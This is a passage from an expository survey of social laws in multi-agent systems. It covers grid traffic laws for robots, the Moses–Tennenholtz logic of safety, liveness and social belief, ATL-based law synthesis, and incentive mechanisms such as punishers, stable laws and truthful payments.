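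Wu and colleagues generalise minimality by subtracting the burden of a law's restrictions from the law's value, so a stricter law can be preferable if its benefits are large enough. But they assume that every forbidden action burdens a given agent equally, so a ban on stopping would burden a robot only as much as a ban on keeping left, even if the robot badly needed to stop.

### Traffic laws on a grid

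Shoham and Tennenholtz show how much difference the choice of law can make. They consider robots on an n-by-n grid, where two robots collide if they occupy the same square. Their first law makes every robot follow the same snaking path through all the squares and back to the start. This prevents collisions without requiring sensors, but a trip can take on the order of n² steps. On a 100-by-100 grid, a robot whose destination is the square just behind it needs 9,999 steps, whereas a robot alone on the grid could reach any square in at most 198.

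Under their second law, a coarse grid of one-way roads covers the squares, and robots pass through the junctions first come, first served. Robots choose their own routes along these roads but may turn only a few times. To reach a square between the roads, a robot enters the block at a fixed point, waits a set time, then crosses to the opposite corner by a route of its choice. Every crossing takes the same number of steps, so a robot that enters later can't catch up with one ahead of it.

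If a trip would take a robot t steps alone, this law guarantees a plan that takes t + 2n + o(n) steps. The last term covers delays that become negligible relative to n as the grid grows. Without that term, a 100-step trip on the 100-by-100 grid takes 300 steps, which is the "factor of 3" that Shoham and Tennenholtz mention. The guarantee is much weaker for short trips, since a trip to the next square could take 201 steps.

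The result also requires that robots can detect others on neighbouring squares, and their number can grow only in proportion to the square root of n. With a constant of proportionality of 1, a 100-by-100 grid allows ten robots. The fifty robots in Moses and Tennenholtz's warehouse would need a grid of 2,500 by 2,500.

Even within this law, the right amount of restriction depends on whether the designer cares more about energy or time. A robot can switch off its engine during the compulsory wait, so on long trips it uses almost no more energy than it would alone. If time matters more, the designer can drop the wait. Each trip then takes about 1.5 times as long as it would if the robot were alone, provided the first step after a stop takes only 1.5 times as long as an ordinary step.

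Shoham and Tennenholtz give another law for larger numbers of robots, up to about n. Robots start on the bottom row, cross the grid by any shortest path to the opposite corner, and return along the edges. They can reach any destination within 4n steps, or 400 on the 100-by-100 grid. This law needs no sensors either, so the snaking law is slow mainly because of its route. But a robot with several errands may have to go round more than once, which Shoham and Tennenholtz use to warn against laws that are too restrictive. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz later proved that a similar grid law is both simple and minimal, so the two standards don't always conflict, although they do on the ring.

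### When actions have random effects

Fernandez and colleagues measure the same trade-off in environments where actions can go wrong. E is the reward an agent can expect from its best plan if the others keep to their default behaviour, and α is the fraction of E that it is sure to keep when all the agents follow such plans. α × E is then the reward it can expect even in the worst case.

A speed limit of ten miles an hour, for example, would give a high α but a low E. Suppose a liberal law gives an agent an E of 10 and an α of 0.5, while a stricter law gives it 6 and 1. The agent can count on 5 under the liberal law and 6 under the stricter one, so it is better off with the stricter law. An agent with different numbers might prefer the liberal law. Fernandez and colleagues leave it to the designer to balance such interests. Definition 3.1 avoids the issue by giving all agents the same payoff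 functions.

Their guarantee is weaker than Moses and Tennenholtz's, because it covers only the other agents' best plans, not everything the law allows.

In the experiments, two agents cross a grid two squares high, with a penalty of 100 for a collision. Without a law, agents that have to swap corners can choose among many equally good routes, some of which lead to collisions, and α is low. A law that makes them move clockwise and change rows only at the last possible point raises α to 1 if every move succeeds. If moves sometimes fail, no law tested on this grid raises α to 1.

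Fernandez and colleagues also tested a law that makes agents always move slowly. A slow move has a cost of 2 and always succeeds, while a fast move has a cost of 1 but may send the agent to the wrong square. If fast moves never fail, the law is a useless restriction. When fast moves succeed 60% or 80% of the time, it helps agents travelling in opposite directions in separate lanes. For agents swapping corners under the clockwise law, it helps on short grids but hurts on longer ones. Without the clockwise law, moving slowly doesn't make swapping corners any safer, so it only raises the agents' costs. They suggest that a better law might require agents to slow down only when another agent is nearby.

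## Stating the rules, reasoning with them and relying on obedience

Once a designer has chosen a law, a manufacturer has to build robots that can follow it, and the robots have to plan around it. Moses and Tennenholtz therefore give a logical model that all of them can use to work out what a law implies. The model comes with a formal language for stating what each agent knows and what it may do.

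The model is a set of possible worlds, each describing how things might be at one moment. An agent *knows* a fact if the fact is true in every world that the agent can't tell apart from the actual one. Ableᵢ(w) is the set of actions that agent i can physically perform in world w. All the agents act at once, and the next world depends on the current world, their actions and any messages from outside, such as a customer's new order. The model represents a goal as the set of worlds in which the agent has achieved it.

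A social law adds a second set, Legalᵢ(w), which contains the actions that agent i may perform in world w. It has to meet three conditions:

- If an agent can't tell two worlds apart, it may perform the same actions in both. An agent therefore always knows what it may do.
- Every permitted action is physically possible.
- At least one action is always permitted.

Doing nothing counts as an action, so a law can exclude it from the permitted set to require a robot to put out a fire.

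Together, the first two conditions mean that if a robot can't tell whether a door is locked, no law can permit it to open the door, even when the door is unlocked. The law must permit the same actions in both cases. Since the robot can't open a locked door, the law can only permit it to try the handle.

### Safety and liveness

Moses and Tennenholtz call any system that meets these conditions a *normative system*. Its rules may still be useless or dangerous. To get a *social system*, the designer also chooses a set of acceptable worlds and a set of socially acceptable goals. A world is *legally reachable* if the agents can get there from a possible starting world without anyone breaking the law. The law must then meet two requirements:

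- **Safety:** every legally reachable world is acceptable.
- **Liveness:** in every legally reachable world, an agent whose current goal is acceptable has a lawful plan that attains it, as long as the others obey.

At a birthday party, for example, the law may forbid anyone from eating the whole cake, but anyone who wants a piece must be able to get one.

The liveness requirement says that a plan must exist, but the agent may not know which plan it is. Suppose a robot has to fetch a parcel from behind one of two doors, and opening either door locks the other for good. Opening the correct door is a lawful plan that works, so the requirement is met wherever the parcel is, but a robot that doesn't know where it is can only guess. The automata model avoids this problem because it requires a single plan that works wherever the other agents start.

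The designer uses the model to check what happens when a rule is added or dropped, and may revise the acceptable worlds and goals after learning more about the environment. The manufacturer takes the law as given and checks whether a robot has the hardware and software to follow it. The robot uses the law to work out what the others will do. Neither the manufacturer nor the robot needs the list of acceptable worlds, because both can reason directly about the legally reachable ones.

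People usually state laws in broader terms than lists of permitted actions, so Moses and Tennenholtz show how to define some broader rules within the model. One is that neighbours must help if someone's house is on fire. A law enforces this rule if, whenever the owner and the neighbours together could lawfully put the fire out, the owner has a plan that is sure to put it out as long as everyone obeys the law. This definition has a loophole, because a law that forbade the neighbours to carry water might leave them no lawful way to help, and it would then count as enforcing the rule.

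### Believing that others have obeyed

A driver with a green light usually assumes that no car is about to come through on red. The driver doesn't know this, because somebody could be breaking the law. Moses and Tennenholtz call this kind of assumption a *social belief*. An agent socially believes a fact if two things hold:

1. It knows that the fact is true if the world is legally reachable.
2. It does not know that the world is not legally reachable.

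With K for knowledge and B for social belief, Bᵢφ means Kᵢ(legal → φ) and not Kᵢ(not legal). Social beliefs can be false only if somebody has broken the law.

Proposition 4.3(3) connects these beliefs with the rules a designer can impose. Suppose a robot must leave the building if an alarm is ringing, and otherwise must not leave. The proposition states that if the robot believes this rule holds, it also believes either that the alarm is ringing or that it isn't. The proof is by contradiction:

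1. Suppose the robot believes neither. Then there are two legally reachable worlds that it can't tell apart from the actual one, one with the alarm ringing and one with the alarm silent.
2. In the first world, the only action it may perform is to leave.
3. In the second, it may not leave.
4. But the robot can't tell these worlds apart, so it must have the same permitted actions in both, which is a contradiction.

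A designer therefore can't impose this rule on a deaf robot with no other source of information. Relaxing the rule so that the robot may leave or stay when the alarm is silent wouldn't help, because the robot can't tell whether the alarm is ringing. If leaving is the only action permitted when the alarm rings, it must also be the only one permitted when the alarm is silent. Moses and Tennenholtz's proof covers this weaker rule too, although the proposition doesn't mention it.

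The manufacturer could fit a microphone, or the law could require anyone who sounds the alarm to switch on a lamp at the same moment. A deaf robot that sees no lamp lit then believes that the alarm is silent. If somebody sounds the alarm without switching on the lamp, this belief is false and the robot stays in the building, although it has broken no law. The robot can also conclude that the alarm is ringing if it sees another robot leave under the original rule.

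### Alice, Bob and the door

Proposition 4.4 introduces goals. Alice has an acceptable goal behind a door, and she can reach it only if Bob opens the door. The liveness requirement guarantees her a plan that works as long as everyone obeys the law. If Bob were free to leave the door shut, she would have no such plan, so the designer concludes that the law must require Bob to open it.

Bob can reason in the other direction. Suppose David asks him whether Alice is trying to reach that goal. Bob believes she can't reach it unless he opens the door, and he knows he doesn't have to open it. If it were her goal, the law would require him to open it, so he concludes that it isn't. The first part of the proposition is the general form of this reasoning. If Bob believes that nobody can bring about the goal unless he performs a certain action, he believes either that Alice doesn't have this goal or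 that he must perform the action.

The printed statement omits two qualifications or makes them easy to overlook. The goal has to be socially acceptable, since the law doesn't guarantee any others. The action also has to be necessary *now*. If Bob could open the door just as well in five minutes, he can't conclude anything from being free to leave it shut now.

The proposition also shows that a law may have to require more of agents when goals are private. Alice's goal may come from a message that only she has received. If Bob can't tell whether she wants to go through, and this is his last chance to open the door, the law has to make him open it either way. Under a rule that Alice must tell Bob when she needs the door, he would have to open it only then, so communication can reduce how much a law demands.

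The second part of the proposition requires the designer's law to forbid any action in a legally reachable world that would make it impossible for all the agents together to reach an acceptable world.

### Checking laws with temporal logic

Moses and Tennenholtz give a language for stating laws but no software for checking them. Later researchers mostly turned to alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, a language for stating what groups of agents can bring about over time, whatever the others do. For example, researchers can state in ATL that two robots together can ensure an aisle is eventually clear. Moses and Tennenholtz use similar statements about what agents can achieve by lawful means.

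The advantage of ATL is that it already has model checkers, which are programs that test whether a formula is true in a given model. Van der Hoek and colleagues show that designers can use them to test whether a law achieves its purpose, and can express the problems of whether such a law exists and how to find one in the same way. According to Wu and colleagues, checking a formula takes time proportional to its length multiplied by the number of transitions in the model. This is fast for small systems, but as with the automata, the model can grow exponentially with the number of robots.

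*Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2024) also uses ATL inside the law. Shoham and Tennenholtz's laws attach a simple condition, such as "the aisle is empty", to an action. Galimullin and Kuijer allow any ATL formula as the condition, so a law could let a robot enter an aisle only if the robots already there can still get out. Finding a law remains NP-complete, even when the designer wants several laws at once. The hard part of the proof is showing that the conditions never need to be very long, because a formula of polynomial length can distinguish any two states that differ in a way that matters.

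Moses and Tennenholtz don't allow a law to forbid every action. Galimullin and Kuijer do, but if a law forbids everything an agent could do in some state, they treat it as not applying to that agent there, and the agent may do anything. This can have odd results when a designer combines laws. If a robot has to turn left or right, and one law forbids left turns while another forbids right turns, the robot may turn either way under the combined law.

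Their model also leaves out what agents can distinguish, so it allows a designer to impose the alarm rule on a deaf robot. Wu and colleagues mention an extension of ATL that includes knowledge, which other researchers have used for social laws.

### What happens when an agent breaks the law?

Suppose one of the fifty warehouse robots sees another drive through a red light. It now knows that the world is not legally reachable, so it fails the second condition for social belief for every fact. It can no longer socially believe that the other 48 robots will keep to the right, even if none of them has ever broken a rule. It still knows what it may do and can plan with whatever it knows for certain. But the law no longer guarantees that it can reach its goal, because the liveness requirement covers only legally reachable worlds.

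If a robot has a reliable memory, seeing one violation permanently ends its social beliefs, because no lawful history leads to a world in which a robot correctly remembers a violation. If nobody notices a violation, the robots keep their social beliefs, but some of these may be false. The 1995 model has nothing like the 1989 paper's strategies for tolerating rogue agents.

Moses and Tennenholtz acknowledge that they assume obedience and don't consider agents' incentives to cooperate. They call adding incentives "one of the most challenging directions for future work".

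Assuming that agents will obey the law is reasonable if one company programs every robot, but much less so if the agents have different owners. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Gilad Zlotkin and Jeffrey Rosenschein object that obedience may not be "stable", because an agent might do better by breaking the law while everyone else obeys it. They want rules that each agent has its own reason to follow, so that the rules still work when agents with new owners join. Their protocols need less obedience than a social law does, but they still assume that agents keep to a deal even when they would gain by breaking it.

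### Enforcement by reliable agents

*On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* starts from a warehouse whose law requires robots to return every tool to its place. The law works well until a new designer, under pressure from his bosses, builds a robot that saves time by not returning tools. Brafman and Tennenholtz suggest that the original designer should program some reliable robots to punish such behaviour, and make sure everyone knows they will. If the threat is strong enough, breaking the law is never worthwhile, and the reliable robots never have to punish anyone.

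They work out how many punishers this takes in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, where agents meet in random pairs. Two agents that obey the law get 2 each. An agent that breaks it against an obedient one gets 10, and the obedient one gets −10. If both break it, each gets −5. A punisher responds to a lawbreaker by breaking the law too. Compared with obeying, a lawbreaker gains 8 whenever it meets an ordinary agent and loses 7 whenever it meets a punisher. To make lawbreaking unprofitable, the designer needs more than eight punishers for every seven ordinary agents, or just over 53% of the law-abiding population.

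Harsher punishments would reduce the large number of police needed. If a punisher could lower a lawbreaker's payoff by 80 instead of 7, slightly more than one agent in eleven would be enough. Theorem 1 identifies the harshest punishment available. The punisher ignores its own payoff and plays to make the offender's payoff as low as possible, assuming that the offender responds as well as it can.

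The designer can also choose a law that is less tempting to break. In a second version of the game, two agents who cooperate get 0 each instead of 2, and the other payoffs stay the same. A law that makes both agents cooperate then has the same total payoff as a law that makes the first agent give way and lets the second take advantage. By Brafman and Tennenholtz's formula, punishers must make up more than two-thirds of the agents a lawbreaker might meet under the cooperative law, but only more than a third under the unequal one. The unequal law looks unfair in any one meeting, but agents take both roles equally often, so on average they do equally well under either law.

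This approach still relies on obedience, but only from agents that the designer controls. It also requires the punishers to find out who has broken the law, and it assumes that lawbreakers respond rationally to threats.

### Laws that cautious agents have no reason to break

In *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, Tennenholtz (1998) writes that the theory had neglected stability, and looks for laws that need no punishers. He assumes that agents judge each strategy by its worst possible result. A law is *stable* if it guarantees each agent a satisfactory payoff, no forbidden strategy has a better worst case than a permitted one while the other agent obeys, and an agent does equally well with any permitted strategy.

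Tennenholtz shows that a law can be more stable if it leaves agents some choice instead of telling them exactly what to do, because law-abiding agents are then harder to exploit. Suppose two investors can each choose A, B, C or D, and both do reasonably well if they stick to A and B. If the second investor knows that the first will choose A, it can do better with D, but D does badly against B. If it knows that the first will choose B, it can do better with C, but C does badly against A. A law that requires the first investor to choose A therefore gives the second a reason to break it. If the law permits both A and B, the second investor can't tell which it will face, and neither C nor D is safe.

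Stable laws don't always exist, and Tennenholtz proves that finding one is NP-complete. In the prisoner's dilemma with the 53% threshold, no stable law guarantees each agent 2. If the law requires both agents to cooperate, a lawbreaker gets 10 for certain, so even the most cautious agent would break it. If the law lets one of them not cooperate, the other is no longer guaranteed 2. The tool-stealing robot is in much the same position, which is why the warehouse needs punishers or some other incentive.

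The result also depends on the investors being cautious. An investor who thinks the other will probably choose A may well take a chance on D. Tennenholtz argues that caution is realistic for a firm that has signed a contract to deliver certain results, since it cares about what it can guarantee. He also extends the investment example to agents that want to minimise their greatest regret, but not to those that maximise expected payoff.

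### Paying agents to accept restrictions

Wu and colleagues propose to pay agents for the actions they give up. Each agent reports what a ban on one action would cost it, and the designer uses the reports to choose a law and the payments. Agents could exaggerate their costs, so Wu and colleagues design the payments so that each agent does best by reporting truthfully.

Suppose each ban has a true cost of 10 to an agent. Given the other agents' reports, the designer would ban two of its actions if it reported a cost below 15, one if it reported between 15 and 20, and none above that. Under the rule, the agent receives 15 for one ban and 20 for the other, which are the reported costs at which the designer would drop each ban. If the agent is honest, it receives 35 for bans that cost it 20, so it gains 15. If it claims a cost of 16, it receives 20 for a single ban and gains only 10. An honest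 agent never loses by taking part.

The most profitable law isn't always a social system in Moses and Tennenholtz's sense. In Wu and colleagues' example, two agents share a storage device. The most profitable of the laws they compare forbids each agent to write while the other has control. It is worth 90 to the designer and costs the agents 25, for a profit of 65, but neither agent can be sure of ever getting control. A stricter law also requires the agent in control to write at once instead of holding on to the device, which guarantees both agents a turn. It is worth 106 but costs 50, so the profit falls to 56. If access to the storage is an acceptable goal, only the stricter law meets the liveness requirement.

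Wu and colleagues describe their method as self-enforcing, but the payments only give agents a reason to accept the law. In the model, a forbidden action becomes unavailable once the designer has chosen the law, so no agent can take the money and still perform the action. A real robot might be able to do both. The agent in the example above could then collect its 35, ignore both bans and avoid the cost of 20, unless somebody checks what it does and can withhold the payment.
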